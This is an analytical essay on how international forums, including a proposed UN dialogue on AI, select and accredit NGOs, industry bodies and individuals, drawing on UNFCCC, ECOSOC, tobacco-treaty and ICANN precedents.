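A trade union has members who pay dues and can vote its leaders out. This kind of membership is the closest most outside groups come to an election, and a secretariat can check it. La Via Campesina, an international network of peasant organisations, stresses its grassroots members for similar reasons.

But people with greater needs aren't necessarily better able to organise. Welfare claimants have little money for dues, many of them claim only for a while, and some would rather not be known as claimants. The agency's staff are much more likely to have a union. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count "associational strength" as an illegitimate source of influence, because groups above a certain size gain more leverage than their numbers alone would give them. They also recognise that abolishing this advantage would damage freedom of association.

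Helping weaker groups to organise is the more promising response. Saward (2016), in *Fragments of equality in representative politics*, mentions Philippe Schmitter's proposal to give every citizen vouchers of equal value to pass to interest groups of their choice. But official help carries risks, and Saward cites Sarah Maddison's finding that a series of elected national bodies for Aboriginal Australians failed partly because the government had created and funded them. Nobody could hand out vouchers worldwide for a two-day meeting. An AI forum could more realistically pay for weaker groups' travel and preparation, but then a donor or an official would choose whom to help.

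### Representation through governments alone

In 2000, after protesters had shut down trade talks in Seattle, *The Economist* asked "Who elected Oxfam?" Montanaro's *Who Elected Oxfam?* starts from that question to examine representatives whom nobody elected. The magazine argued that governments, at least in the West, answer to voters, while the activists who claimed to act for the world's poor were "unelected, unaccountable and very often unrepresentative". This argument is serious because a welfare claimant and a software executive each have one vote in an election, and no accreditation system has come close to that equality.

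"At least in the West" is a large qualification for a UN body, since many member states don't hold free elections. Voters in the rest choose their diplomats only indirectly, and Sharman reports that scholars now consider state participation alone a weak basis for legitimacy. Small minorities can also lose every election. Aboriginal Australians have equal votes but are too few to form a decisive bloc. The welfare session would have a further problem, because each delegation would speak for the government whose agency runs the software.

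Supporters of this standard can answer that an NGO does not become the representative of a group because the government neglects that group, and that claimants are free to lobby their ministry at home or ask for a place on the delegation. That may work better than accreditation in Geneva where ministers listen, but it would not have helped the Dalit network much, since the Indian government was its main obstacle.

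### Whether NGOs represent anyone

Montanaro shares some of *The Economist*'s worry, since NGOs may come to feel more duty to their donors and less to the people they speak for. But Montanaro argues that this is a reason to treat NGOs as representatives, because others can then hold them to their obligations to those people. NGOs can also reach people whom elected politicians overlook. Martin Luther King, for example, spoke for many Black Americans who had never voted for him.

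Most international NGOs say they are not representatives. Rubenstein (2014), in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, cites a survey in which fewer than 10 percent claimed to speak for the global South or its NGOs. She also found that several major NGOs almost never use the word "represent" on their websites. They prefer to call themselves "partners". Rubenstein thinks they do sometimes represent people, but that it is more useful to ask whether they misuse their power.

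The main example is a section of a 2010 US law that required companies to show that their minerals had not contributed to the conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Two NGOs, ENOUGH in the United States and Global Witness in Britain, helped write it. Academics and activists in the United States and Congo warned that mining companies would leave and tens of thousands of miners would lose their work. Rubenstein concludes that this largely happened, although ENOUGH disagrees. Critics also complained that lawmakers had relied on ENOUGH and hardly heard the Congolese who objected.

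Rubenstein judges that Oxfam's campaign on health insurance in Ghana went better. In a 2011 report, Oxfam and three Ghanaian NGOs said that the national scheme might cover as little as 18 percent of the population, while official figures implied 62 percent. The insurance authority attacked the report, but later changed its method and arrived at a much lower figure. Nobody had elected the NGOs in either case, so the lack of an election can't explain why this campaign went better.

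*The Representative Claim* (Saward, 2006) treats representation as a claim that people can accept or reject by asking, "who are you to tell me what I want?" Such claims can also silence people when a group with good access speaks in their place. Under the test in the 2016 article, a group's claim to speak for others is democratically legitimate to the extent that the people concerned accept it openly and without coercion. Where they can't speak freely, Saward's second-best option is to favour those working to make free speech possible.

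A conference secretariat would find the test hard to apply, because most welfare claimants would never learn that somebody had spoken for them in Geneva, and their silence wouldn't mean they accepted it. A forum could at least ask each applicant whom it speaks for, if anyone, and how those people can object. An NGO that speaks for nobody may still deserve a place for its knowledge, but organisers shouldn't count it as representing the poor.

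### Who would get the seats, and what a forum could publish

The table applies the five standards to the session on welfare software. The groups are examples, and the last column lists figures or records that would let outsiders check whether a forum had kept to its standard.

| Standard | Who would get most seats | Who could easily be missing | What the forum could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voice for everyone affected | A cross-section of the public, mostly people who are not claiming benefits | Claimants, except as a small minority | Participants and speaking time per million inhabitants, by region |
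| More voice for people affected more | Claimants who depend on the payments, such as disabled people and lone parents | Taxpayers and software suppliers | A ranking of affected groups with reasons, each group's share of speaking time, and answers to groups that asked to join the list |
| Relevant knowledge | Statisticians, auditors, welfare lawyers and developers | Claimants, unless experience counts | The questions the session must answer, whom the forum invited for each, and their declared interests |
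| Organised membership | Unions of agency staff, disability associations and trade associations | Claimants who belong to no group | Each organisation's membership, how it chooses its leaders, and its largest donor's share of its income |
| Governments alone | Diplomats and officials from welfare or digital ministries | Claimants in dispute with their own government | Which delegations consulted claimants beforehand, and what the claimants asked for |

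Most of these would take little effort, because a forum could collect the information when people register. Ranking affected groups would take substantial work and cause arguments, but the arguments would at least be public. Some figures, particularly membership, are easy to inflate, so a secretariat would have to check a sample.

A forum can also use different standards for different seats. For example, the UN chose the members of its scientific panel mainly for their knowledge, but governments still voted on the appointments. Because almost any list of participants will look fair by one of the five standards, a forum that mixes them should state which standard applies to which seats and publish its targets before registration opens.

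## Writing the eligibility criteria

Before the climate conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, the UNFCCC secretariat assessed 354 applications for observer status and found 125 (35 percent) eligible, according to the UNFCCC's *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings* (2026). The conference admitted all 125. It has never rejected an organisation that the secretariat recommended, according to the UNFCCC's *How to obtain observer status*, so nearly all the filtering happens when the secretariat checks applications against the criteria. These figures don't show why the other applicants failed, and some may just have sent incomplete papers. But a forum will struggle to hear from the people most affected if it demands documents they can't obtain.

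The table sets the rules in ECOSOC's resolution 1996/31 beside the instructions that the UNFCCC (2025) gives applicants.

| Criterion | ECOSOC | UNFCCC |
|---|---|---|
| Legal registration | A headquarters, an executive officer and a constitution, but no registration certificate | A certificate that a government authority in the headquarters country has issued, stamped and signed |
| Years of existence | Two years | One full accounting year |
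| Internal democracy | A democratically adopted constitution, and members who control policy by voting or in another democratic and transparent way | Statutes that describe the governing structure, which need not be democratic |
| Sources of money | Mainly affiliates or individual members; other organisations must explain their funding | A financial statement and the names of all donors in the past two years, which the secretariat keeps confidential |
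| Competence | "Recognized standing" in its field, or "a representative character" | Evidence of competence in climate matters from the past 12 months |
| Non-profit status | No rule | A government certificate, or a copy of the law that makes this type of organisation non-profit |
| Independence from governments | No government may have established it; members whom governments appoint must not interfere with its free expression | A body that a government set up, and that reports to it, must prove its independence |
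| Independence from companies | No rule | Companies can't apply, but they may fund or control an applicant |

### Documents that only a government can issue

Requiring a registration certificate protects a forum against a person inventing dozens of organisations to collect badges. The certificate also identifies someone who is legally responsible. But a government can refuse to register a group it dislikes, and the group then can't apply.

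The UNFCCC requires a registration certificate, and accepts no substitute, even from NGOs in countries where they can operate without one. In Switzerland, for example, an association exists in law once its founders have adopted written statutes. Applicants from countries that don't use one of the UN's six official languages also need certified or notarised translations, which are harder for a village association in Indonesia to afford than for a bank lobby.

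Some groups have never wanted to register. The UNFCCC's *Admission and Registration* cites the school strike movement Fridays for Future as an example of a movement that can't get observer status. Its members can attend only if a government, a UN body or an admitted organisation nominates them. Informal workers, such as people who label training data through an app, have a similar problem. They may have a chat group with thousands of members, but no statutes, office or bank account.

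The secretariat made an exception for the Belém conference. The UNFCCC's *Admission of observers* (2025) lists 17 Brazilian organisations that officials could not confirm were fully compliant, and recommends admitting them to that one conference so that the host country's groups would be adequately represented. The 17 include a national confederation of rural workers and family farmers, an institute that fights slave labour, and a committee named after Chico Mendes, the murdered leader of the rubber tappers' union. A similar confederation in Bolivia did not have this option. An AI forum could admit groups from any country to a single meeting, and accept other evidence that they exist, such as letters from two admitted organisations and a record of public meetings.

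### Age and competence

A minimum age for organisations stops a company or a government from filling seats with groups it founded just before a negotiation. It also excludes people who organised because of a recent harm, which is a serious drawback in AI governance. Claimants who lost their benefits to a new fraud detection system would have to wait a year or two before their group could apply.

At the climate talks, the application queue delays new organisations more than the minimum age does. About 1,250 applications were waiting in March 2026, and the secretariat warns that some applicants will wait six or seven years. On that timetable, an organisation that applied in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, could still be waiting in 2029. The secretariat can move applicants from underrepresented regions and the next host's region forward, but this makes everyone else wait longer. A forum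 with too few assessors can therefore keep new organisations out for years even if its minimum age is short.

Competence rules keep out organisations that have no connection with the subject and would use up places. ECOSOC accepts either standing in the field or representative character, so a union of cleaners could qualify without publishing research. The UNFCCC accepts only standing in the field, but it applies this test fairly loosely. If an applicant's statutes don't mention climate, it can submit a strategic plan endorsed by its board instead. A European federation of psychologists' associations and a Pakistani association of clothing manufacturers both passed in 2025.

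The secretariat now plans to strengthen the competence criteria, partly to ensure that observers' goals and activities match the convention's objectives. This might keep out some opponents of climate policy, but it would turn a test of knowledge into a test of opinion. If the Dialogue did the same, officials could reject a group that wants to ban facial recognition or stop the development of more powerful AI, on the grounds that the Dialogue's aims include spreading the technology's benefits. ECOSOC already applies a mild version of this test by requiring applicants to undertake to support the UN's work. A competence rule for an AI forum should cover applicants' knowledge or experience, not whether they agree with the organisers.

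### Internal democracy and members' money

ECOSOC's democracy rule is meant to stop people from appointing themselves as spokespeople. The organisation must have authority to speak for its members, and they must have effective control over what it does. Read strictly, this excludes most research institutes and many campaign groups, whose boards choose their own successors. The phrase "other appropriate democratic and transparent decision-making processes" allows a looser reading, and Human Rights Watch has consultative status although no members elect its board. The rule is also harder to meet in closed societies, because a group whose members risk arrest can't easily hold a congress.

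The funding rule is meant to prevent a single patron from controlling an organisation. ECOSOC expects an organisation's money to come mainly from its affiliates or members. One that relies on grants must explain why "to the satisfaction of the Committee" and declare any direct or indirect support from a government. States on the committee can also delay an applicant by asking questions about its funding.

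Trade associations can meet both rules most easily. Their member companies pay dues, vote on policy and elect a board, so an association of oil producers qualifies, while a small charity that depends on foundation grants has to justify itself. Trade unions do well for the same reason. A forum has good reason to apply such rules to seats reserved for organisations with members, but for other seats they exclude people without improving representation.

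### Why trade associations pass the non-profit test

An organisation is non-profit if it doesn't distribute profits to owners, but it can still exist to raise its members' profits, as many trade associations do. The 125 organisations admitted in Belém include the Gulf Petrochemical and Chemicals Association, the Brazilian Agribusiness Association and the US Grains Council. They passed the same non-profit test as Anti-Slavery International and a movement of Brazilian women who crack babassu nuts for a living.

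The UNFCCC secretariat knows that its non-profit rule admits business groups. In a background note on observers, it describes the "economic" NGOs at its conferences as consisting entirely of non-profit trade associations and business-oriented organisations such as chambers of commerce. The wording of the rule has become a little stricter. The UNFCCC (2021) asked for proof of "non-profit and/or tax-exempt" status, whereas the current instructions ask for proof of non-profit status alone. Trade associations still meet this requirement because they are non-profit in the ordinary legal sense.

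A company that can't apply can therefore send its staff with an eligible association. The International Emissions Trading Association brought 60 people to Belém, including delegates from ExxonMobil, BP and TotalEnergies. ICANN has had a related problem with trademark interests in its noncommercial group. The non-profit test still stops companies from collecting badges in their own names, but a forum that reports its non-profit participants as "civil society" will count industry lobbyists among them.

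### Government-organised NGOs

Some governments found or control NGOs and present them as independent. These NGOs can use up speaking time praising the government, or contradict its critics while appearing to speak as ordinary citizens. The UNFCCC tells bodies that carry out government work and can't prove their independence to join a government delegation instead. It also excludes local authorities and political parties, and requires research institutes to give evidence of academic freedom.

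These rules work reasonably well against openly official bodies but much less well against disguised ones, because the proof consists largely of certificates and statutes, which the government behind the organisation can supply. The same government can deny certificates to independent groups, so strict paperwork requirements may even improve a front organisation's chances. Formal separation from government also proves little. The US National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are state regulators, was accepted as an NGO in 2025. Its case shows how close to government an organisation can be and still pass the test, though there is nothing sinister about it.

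A drafter could ask who appoints and can dismiss the organisation's leaders, how much of its income comes from the government, and whether officials sit on its board. ECOSOC already asks organisations seeking accreditation to UN conferences for the names and nationalities of their board members. The drafter could also ask whether the organisation has ever publicly disagreed with the government, though an apolitical scientific society might have had no occasion to.

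### Excluding an industry: the tobacco treaty

Most eligibility criteria concern an organisation's form, while conflict-of-interest rules concern whose interests it serves. The strictest well-known example is Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which obliges states to protect their tobacco policies from the tobacco industry's commercial and other vested interests. The parties' 2008 guidelines describe the conflict between the industry's interests and public health as fundamental and irreconcilable.

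Under the criteria in the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control's *Applications for the status of observer to the Conference of the Parties* (2025), an NGO can't become an observer if it has accepted tobacco money, has a vested interest in the tobacco industry, is affiliated with the industry or works in only one country. Eight NGOs applied in 2025, and the bureau, a small group of officers from member states, recommended rejecting all except Economics for Health, a research group at Johns Hopkins University.

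The bureau listed five possible grounds for the seven rejections without saying which applied to which applicant. One of the rejected applicants was the Turkish Green Crescent Society, a charity that fights addiction. It may have failed only because its work is national, but a reader could easily suspect tobacco funding. An AI forum that excludes organisations because of their funding should tell each one, and the public, which ground applied.

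The World Health Organization's wider Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which its member states adopted in 2016, relies more on classification. It separates NGOs, private sector entities, philanthropic foundations and academic institutions. An association of companies counts as private sector even if it makes no profit, and so does any body that isn't at "arm's length" from its commercial sponsors. The organisation publishes information about each body's governance and funding in a register. It refuses to deal with the tobacco and arms industries, but other business associations can attend its meetings, labelled as such. If somebody checks the sponsors, this solves the problem that the UNFCCC's non-profit test leaves open.

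### Disclosure at the climate talks

Developing countries have asked for a similar distinction at the climate talks for at least a decade. In May 2016 Ecuador led a call for rules that would separate participants with commercial interests from the rest, Chiew reported for the Third World Network (TWN), a research and advocacy group. Later that year, TWN reported, the United States and Australia objected that nobody had a clear understanding of "conflict of interest" and that the proposal was meant to restrict participation. The Global Campaign to Demand Climate Justice (2024) was still asking for an accountability framework and stricter accreditation.

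The talks have adopted a form of disclosure instead. At Belém, organisers for the first time expected everyone outside government delegations to state publicly who was paying for their participation and to confirm that their objectives matched the convention's. *Fossil fuel lobbyists flood COP30 climate talks in Brazil* (2025), by Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of more than 450 organisations, counts over 1,600 fossil-fuel lobbyists, about one participant in 25. Of these, 164 had government badges, whose holders did not have to make either statement. About 599 had "Party overflow" badges, which governments give to guests outside their official teams.

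Researchers in the coalition make these counts by checking the provisional list of participants line by line. The counts rely on the affiliations people give, and may be too low because, according to Brice Böhmer of Transparency International, more than half of delegation members in Belém withheld or obscured theirs. They also measure only attendance, and someone who registered may have spent two weeks in an exhibition pavilion and had no effect on any text.

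Comparing years is also risky. Global Witness, a campaign group, counted 636 lobbyists at the 2022 conference, leaving out finance, agribusiness and petrochemicals. Its *Record number of fossil fuel lobbyists granted access to COP28 climate talks* gives a figure of 2,456 for Dubai in 2023, and its *Fossil fuel lobbyists eclipse delegations from most climate-vulnerable nations at COP29* gives 1,773 for Baku in 2024.

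For the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Türkiye, Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) lists 103 companies and industry associations whose lobbying the think tank InfluenceMap scores as obstructing climate policy or notably misaligned with it. Sixty are from the fossil-fuel industry, and three are "Big Tech" groups. This method better separates a wind power association from an oil lobby, but it relies on InfluenceMap's judgement. The total isn't comparable with the coalition's earlier figure of 1,600, which counted something else.

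The figures for how these groups got into Antalya are more useful to a drafter. The coalition found 203 of their delegates on NGO badges, 222 on overflow badges, 45 as guests of the host and 31 on official delegations. If these categories don't overlap, eligibility criteria for NGOs could have kept out at most 40 percent of them. *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations* (Anderson, 2026) cites a separate count of 50 fossil-fuel representatives on Italy's delegation alone, up from 12 the year before.

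### The case for keeping industry in

Companies often know things that governments need to know. A handful of firms train the most capable AI models, and diplomats who want to set testing requirements need to learn from them what tests can detect and how long they take. Companies will also have to carry out much of what a forum recommends, and may point out early that a rule can't work. Companies also differ in their interests. The organisations admitted in Belém include Brazil's wind and solar associations as well as its aluminium association. In AI, a start-up in Nairobi that builds on free models wants different rules from a company that sells access to its own.

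The Antalya figures add a practical argument. A company that can't use an NGO's badge can ask a friendly government for one, which may bring it closer to the negotiators and exempt it from disclosure.

Campaigners can reply that a forum can hear a company's evidence without giving it a seat for the whole meeting. That reply works well for knowledge but less well for the diversity of business interests, because somebody would have to choose which companies to hear. The comparison with tobacco is also limited, because the tobacco treaty exists to reduce use of the industry's product, while the Dialogue has a cluster on AI's opportunities. AI companies have a direct conflict of interest over liability, safety testing or the sale of surveillance tools, but much less of one over teaching people to use AI. This is a reason to restrict their role by topic instead of excluding them from everything.

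### AI nonprofits and the people who fund them

Many of the nonprofits that work on AI depend on funders with a stake or a strong opinion. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, is funded by its member companies. Partnership on AI, whose head co-led a session in Geneva, has company backing but also includes charities and universities. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has paid for a large share of the work on catastrophic risks from AI, mostly with money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which helped pay for travel to Geneva, get most of their income from the German state.

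Funding of this kind doesn't prove that the funder dictates an organisation's views, because a philanthropist who worries about AI risk will look for groups that already share the worry. The main difficulty for a forum is counting independent views. If seven of ten safety groups in a room have the same main donor, organisers may think they are hearing seven independent assessments when one person's priorities helped to select them all. Civil society funders can also be industry investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds AI safety groups and was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic.

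| Rule | Nonprofit with company money | Nonprofit with one strongly opinionated donor | Nonprofit with government money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion, as for tobacco | Out, however small the company's share | In, unless the rule also covers donors who own shares in AI companies | In, unless a separate rule covers governments |
| Public disclosure | In, with the company's share of income visible | In, and readers can see which groups share a donor | In, with the government's share visible |
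| Separate categories | Among the companies if they control it, otherwise among the NGOs | Among the NGOs, while the donor's foundation has its own category | On the government's delegation if it takes instructions, otherwise among the NGOs |

A rule excluding groups that take corporate support is simple to state, but in AI it would exclude the wrong ones. It would bar a university laboratory that accepted free computing time from a cloud company, or a digital rights group in Ghana with one small corporate grant, while a rich company could route its money through an intermediary. Requiring disclosure instead keeps these groups in, but it leaves readers to judge whether the funding matters and doesn't stop an industry from sending ten associations. It can also endanger people whose government punishes them for taking foreign money. Separate categories for industry and civil society stop trade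 associations from inflating the number of civil society participants, but deciding which groups are independent of their sponsors takes judgement, and applicants will need a way to appeal.

Combining separate categories with disclosure seems best for most AI forums. Applicants could name every funder that provides more than, say, 10 percent of their income, and declare free computing time, seconded staff and shares in AI companies. The forum would publish this information, but applicants at risk could name their donors to the secretariat in confidence. The forum could then limit exclusion to organisations that lie on the form, or to sessions that discuss a company's own liability.

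Government delegations would need to make the same disclosure, because otherwise companies could avoid it by asking for government badges. The June draft conclusions in the UNFCCC's *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings* (2026) ask states to review and verify whom they register, including on overflow badges, but don't require them to publish those people's employers. An AI forum could include the employer of every government and NGO delegate in its list of participants.

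## Admitting individuals through ICANN's election of 2000

All these criteria apply to organisations, so a person who belongs to none can't meet them. In 2000 the domain-name body ICANN let such people vote directly for some of its board members. CBS News reported that anyone aged 16 or over with an e-mail address and a postal address could vote. The voters chose five of ICANN's 19 board members. The election remains the only large attempt to let individuals, rather than accredited organisations, elect members of a global governing board.

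ICANN's founders had set aside nine board seats for ordinary internet users without settling how to fill them. In November 1999 the board favoured an indirect system, in which users would elect a council that would pick the directors. NGOs argued strongly against this at a meeting in Cairo the following March, and the board switched to direct elections for five of the seats, one for each world region. The *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats* by the Carter Center, a US nonprofit that observes elections, describes these debates. Registration had been open for two weeks when the board made the switch, so the first people to sign up did not know what they would be voting for.

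### Registering online and by post

People applied for membership by filling in a form on ICANN's website between 25 February and 31 July. ICANN then posted each of them a letter with a personal identification number, to check that they existed and lived where they said. They had to enter this number on the website by 8 September to activate their membership. From 1 to 10 October they voted online by ranking the candidates in their region. If no candidate had a majority, the one with the fewest votes was eliminated and those ballots went to the voters' next choices.

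ICANN had built its registration system for fewer than 10,000 registrations and received more than 158,000 (ICANN, 2000). Its servers could not keep up in July, and many people who tried to register could not. ICANN refused to extend the deadline because that would have pushed the election into the next year.

The table combines these registrations with the count in ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000) and the votes reported in Palfrey's *The End of the Experiment* (2004).

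| Region | Registered | Activated | Voted | Voters as share of registered | Director elected | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 93,782 | 38,246 | 17,745 | 19% | Masanobu Katoh, Japan | ICANN's committee |
| Europe | 35,942 | 23,442 | 11,309 | 31% | Andy Mueller-Maguhn, Germany | Members |
| North America | 21,596 | 10,632 | 3,449 | 16% | Karl Auerbach, United States | Members |
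| Latin America and Caribbean | 6,486 | 3,548 | 1,402 | 22% | Ivan Moura Campos, Brazil | ICANN's committee |
| Africa | 787 | 315 | 130 | 17% | Nii Quaynor, Ghana | ICANN's committee |
| Total | 158,593 | 76,183 | 34,035 | 21% | | |

More than half of those who registered never activated their membership, partly because of problems with the post. *The Public Voice, Legitimacy, and ICANN* (2001), an interim report by the NGO and Academic ICANN Study, counts 10,334 returned letters. ICANN had addressed them all in the Latin alphabet, which probably made delivery harder in China. In Africa, many people used the internet only for e-mail and could not easily complete a web form. But North Americans had few of these problems and activated their memberships at an even lower rate, so many people must have lost interest.

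Giving each region one seat kept the rich regions from taking all five, but it made votes very unequal. One African vote carried as much weight as 136 from Asia and the Pacific. Quaynor won a seat with 67 votes, while Kuo-Wei Wu of Taiwan had 765 endorsements, three fewer than he needed to get on the ballot. The committee that designed the rules had assumed that a later, worldwide vote for the other four seats would restore some balance, but ICANN never held that vote.

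### The registration race in Asia

On 22 May 2000 Japan had 338 registered members, about as many as South Korea. By 31 July it had 38,931. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study's final report, *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001), traces much of the rise to the Japan ICANN Forum, an industry campaign with strong government support. Its organisers feared that Japan would lose its only director. Member companies e-mailed employees asking them to register, and later told them whom to vote for. A banner on Yahoo! Japan brought in many more. One internal document reportedly gave the electronics company Hitachi a quota of 1,500 registrations, three from each office and section.

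Other countries responded, and China went from 71 members on 19 July to 33,670 on 31 July, helped by a draw in which people who registered could win a computer. Few of these new members activated their membership in time. Katoh, an employee of the Japanese company Fujitsu, won 78 percent of the region's vote. Civil society groups from Japan, South Korea and Australia had backed another Japanese candidate, Yukika Matsumoto, who did not reach the ballot.

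Members of the Japanese forum said they had checked the rules and found nothing that prohibited the campaign. They seem to have been right. Until recently, Japanese employers had also often told their staff how to vote in national elections. Still, admitting individuals had not kept organisations out, because a company that could not vote in its own name could ask thousands of employees to vote.

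### Why Europe and North America elected critics

A board-appointed nominating committee put some candidates on the ballot. Others could get on by collecting endorsements from 2 percent of their region's active members, with a minimum of 20 people and supporters in at least two countries. ICANN had first proposed 10 percent, which would probably have kept off almost all candidates the committee had not chosen. The committee still had an advantage because each ballot could hold only seven names and it chose first. In Europe, its nominees took five of the seven places.

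Members' nominees won in Europe and North America anyway. Auerbach had a long record of attacking ICANN's management. Mueller-Maguhn, a spokesman for the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, held nearly the same views of ICANN, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stirring the ‘Dot-Whatever’ Pot*. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study suggests that voters in these regions chose members' nominees partly because they distrusted the nominating committee, which did not explain its choices. The Carter Center found that some candidates in these regions also ran openly against the sitting board, while candidates elsewhere mostly stressed their technical qualifications.

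The voting system helped Auerbach, who had 31 percent of first preferences and won in the fifth round. Mueller-Maguhn may have benefited from a national bloc, much as Katoh did. Germans made up 57 percent of Europe's registrations after heavy coverage in the German press, though the regional totals don't show how Germans voted.

Five directors could not outvote the other fourteen, but as directors they had legal rights that observers don't. In 2002 Auerbach sued ICANN for access to its corporate records, which California law lets directors inspect, and won.

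### What the observers found

The day after the vote, the Carter Center (2000) called the elections "reasonably free, open, and competitive" and said it had seen no deliberate attempt to disenfranchise voters or manipulate the count. Its full report is more reserved, praising the security of the online voting itself but finding it virtually impossible to assess whether the voter list was sound or the identification numbers were secure. ICANN had relied largely on good faith, and someone with several e-mail addresses could have registered more than once without much difficulty.

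The observers were not very independent of the people they observed. Charles Costello, who wrote the Carter Center's report, had sat on the committee that designed the election, as the report explains. He then became vice-chair of the committee that ICANN set up to decide what should come next. Three members of the research teams had stood in the election and lost. The Markle Foundation helped pay for the election, the observers and the teams' study. The accounts of what happened still agree closely, and these ties matter more for the recommendations.

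### The dispute over holding another election

The ICANN At-Large Study Committee's *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001) advised against another vote open to everyone with an e-mail address. The committee, chaired by the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt, had three main objections. A country could capture a region by mobilising its citizens, as Japan had shown. Nobody could tell online whether two e-mail addresses belonged to the same person, so fraud would be easy. Checking by post would reduce fraud, but with some 400 million internet users, the cost might ruin ICANN.

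It proposed that individuals who held a domain name and paid a membership fee should elect six of the 19 directors. Companies that sell domain names already had these people's contact details, and usually a record of payment. Domain holders were also directly affected by ICANN's decisions, and anyone else could join them by buying a name.

The NGO and Academic ICANN Study, which wanted direct elections open to all users, rejected an electorate of domain holders. It cited an estimate by VeriSign, which ran .com, that over 80 percent of registrants were commercially oriented organisations, which already had influence elsewhere in ICANN. Bildt's committee also cited VeriSign, which said that over 75 percent of its customers were individuals or firms with fewer than ten employees. Both figures can be true, because a two-person web shop is both small and commercial. But an electorate made up mostly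 of businesses, even small ones, poorly represents people who use the internet without selling anything on it.

The study also had the stronger argument about cost. It put the cost of the 2000 election at about $350,000, or roughly $10 a vote, and calculated that even $1 million would come to less than 4 cents for each .com name. It was less convincing on capture, which it suggested might be little more than a vigorous registration drive. That describes the Yahoo! banner fairly well, but not a manager with a quota to fill. Still, its point that a smaller electorate would be easier to capture is sound and also applies to domain holders.

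The two sides also disagreed about how many directors users should elect. The study wanted at least nine, the number that ICANN's technical and business groups chose. The committee's plan gave users six of the 19 seats. Changing ICANN's bylaws took a two-thirds majority, so the other 13 directors (about 68 percent) could have abolished the users' seats by themselves. The committee saw this risk and recommended making later changes harder.

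Bildt's committee had trouble finding out what users wanted. Its online forum drew 1,163 posts from 100 people, six of whom wrote more than half. Most of the 100 supported elections open to all, but the committee gave more weight to the opposition of ICANN's established groups. It concluded that the wider public mainly wanted a stable internet and would tacitly approve of a structure that provided it, although silence is weak evidence of approval, especially from people who may never have heard of ICANN.

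### Accredited user groups since 2002

On 14 March 2002, in Accra, Ghana, ICANN's board voted to end public elections. ICANN's *ALSC Report and At Large* (2002) records the board's worry about "an easily captureable pool of self-selected and largely unverifiable voters". The board did not adopt the plan for domain holders either, and called instead for a structure built on existing local groups. McCullagh's *ICANN has voted to eliminate public elections* (2002) quotes Auerbach as saying that ICANN had set up a "paternalistic oligarchy". Esther Dyson, a former chair of ICANN who had served on Bildt's committee, still hoped for elections later. The five elected directors' terms ended that December, and no elected directors replaced them.

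ICANN in effect replaced its election with accreditation. Consumer associations, computer clubs and other local groups can apply to become "At-Large Structures", and more than 200 have been accepted. An At-Large Advisory Committee decides on the applications, so no government can block one. The groups belong to five regional organisations, which choose ten of the committee's 15 members, and ICANN's nominating committee picks the other five. People who don't belong to a group can now also join a regional organisation.

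The committee can advise the board on anything that affects individual users. The board must respond but may disagree. Users had no voting director for eight years, but since 2010 the At-Large community has chosen one. Since 2016 the committee has also been one of five bodies that can act together to reject ICANN's budget or remove directors. Users have gone from five directors to one but gained a way to work on policy all year. Many members in 2000 had complained that ICANN gave them nothing to do except vote.

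### Online consultations and citizens' assemblies

An AI forum could also hear from individuals without electing or accrediting anyone. The cheapest way is an open online consultation, which ICANN has tested thoroughly. Palfrey and colleagues at Harvard collected about 100,000 messages sent to ICANN's public forums and mailing lists up to July 2003. They compared the comments on four topics with the board's later decisions and found no strong relationship. In 2002, for example, commenters overwhelmingly opposed a waiting list that VeriSign wanted to sell for domain names already in use, but the board approved it. Recommendations from ICANN's own expert groups and hired reviewers generally matched the board's decisions better than the comments did.

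This doesn't prove that the board ignored the public. Commenters choose themselves, a few of them can dominate a forum, and a board may be right to give one good argument more weight than many angry messages. But commenters can't tell whether the board did that unless somebody explains the decision. The Global Dialogue's organisers could publish the main arguments from the written submissions they receive, with a reply to each.

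A citizens' assembly deals with self-selection more directly. Organisers invite people at random, choose a mix of ages, incomes and backgrounds from those who accept, and give them time to question experts. This prevents a company from filling the room with its staff, as it could fill ICANN's electoral roll. Belgium held an assembly on AI in early 2024, while it chaired meetings of EU ministers. Sixty people met over three weekends and wrote recommendations on how the EU should handle AI. The assembly met too late to shape the AI Act, because EU negotiators had agreed on its main content in December 2023.

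A worldwide assembly would be harder to organise, because there is no global register to draw names from and the members would need interpreters. Sixty people also can't speak for every affected group, and nobody can vote them out. An assembly would therefore work better alongside accredited organisations than in place of them. To influence the Dialogue's agenda, the assembly would have to meet before the co-chairs choose the main topics.

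## Vetting by states and the power to object

An organisation that meets ECOSOC's written criteria still needs approval from the Committee on NGOs, which has 19 member governments. No member has a formal veto, but any one can postpone the decision by asking a question, and can postpone it again by asking another at the next session. At the UN cybersecurity talks, one state can keep an organisation out altogether, while at the climate talks a third of the states present must object.

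### How an application moves through the committee

The NGO Branch, an office of the UN secretariat, does a clerical check of each application before the committee sees it, according to ISHR's handbook for applicants (2021). The branch doesn't decide who gets status, but its capacity limits how many applications reach the committee. It put forward 237 new applications in January 2026 and only 102 in May. Its head had warned in January that the number might fall because the office was shrinking, according to ISHR's *NGO Committee revokes status for accredited groups through gravely concerning process* (2026).

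The committee meets twice a year in New York, usually in January and May. At the start of the May 2026 session, the vice-chair proposed spending one minute on each new application and two on each deferred one, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. The chair reads out a name and asks for questions or comments. If no member speaks, the committee recommends the organisation for special consultative status and moves to the next. If a member asks a question, the secretariat sends it to the applicant and the application stays pending.

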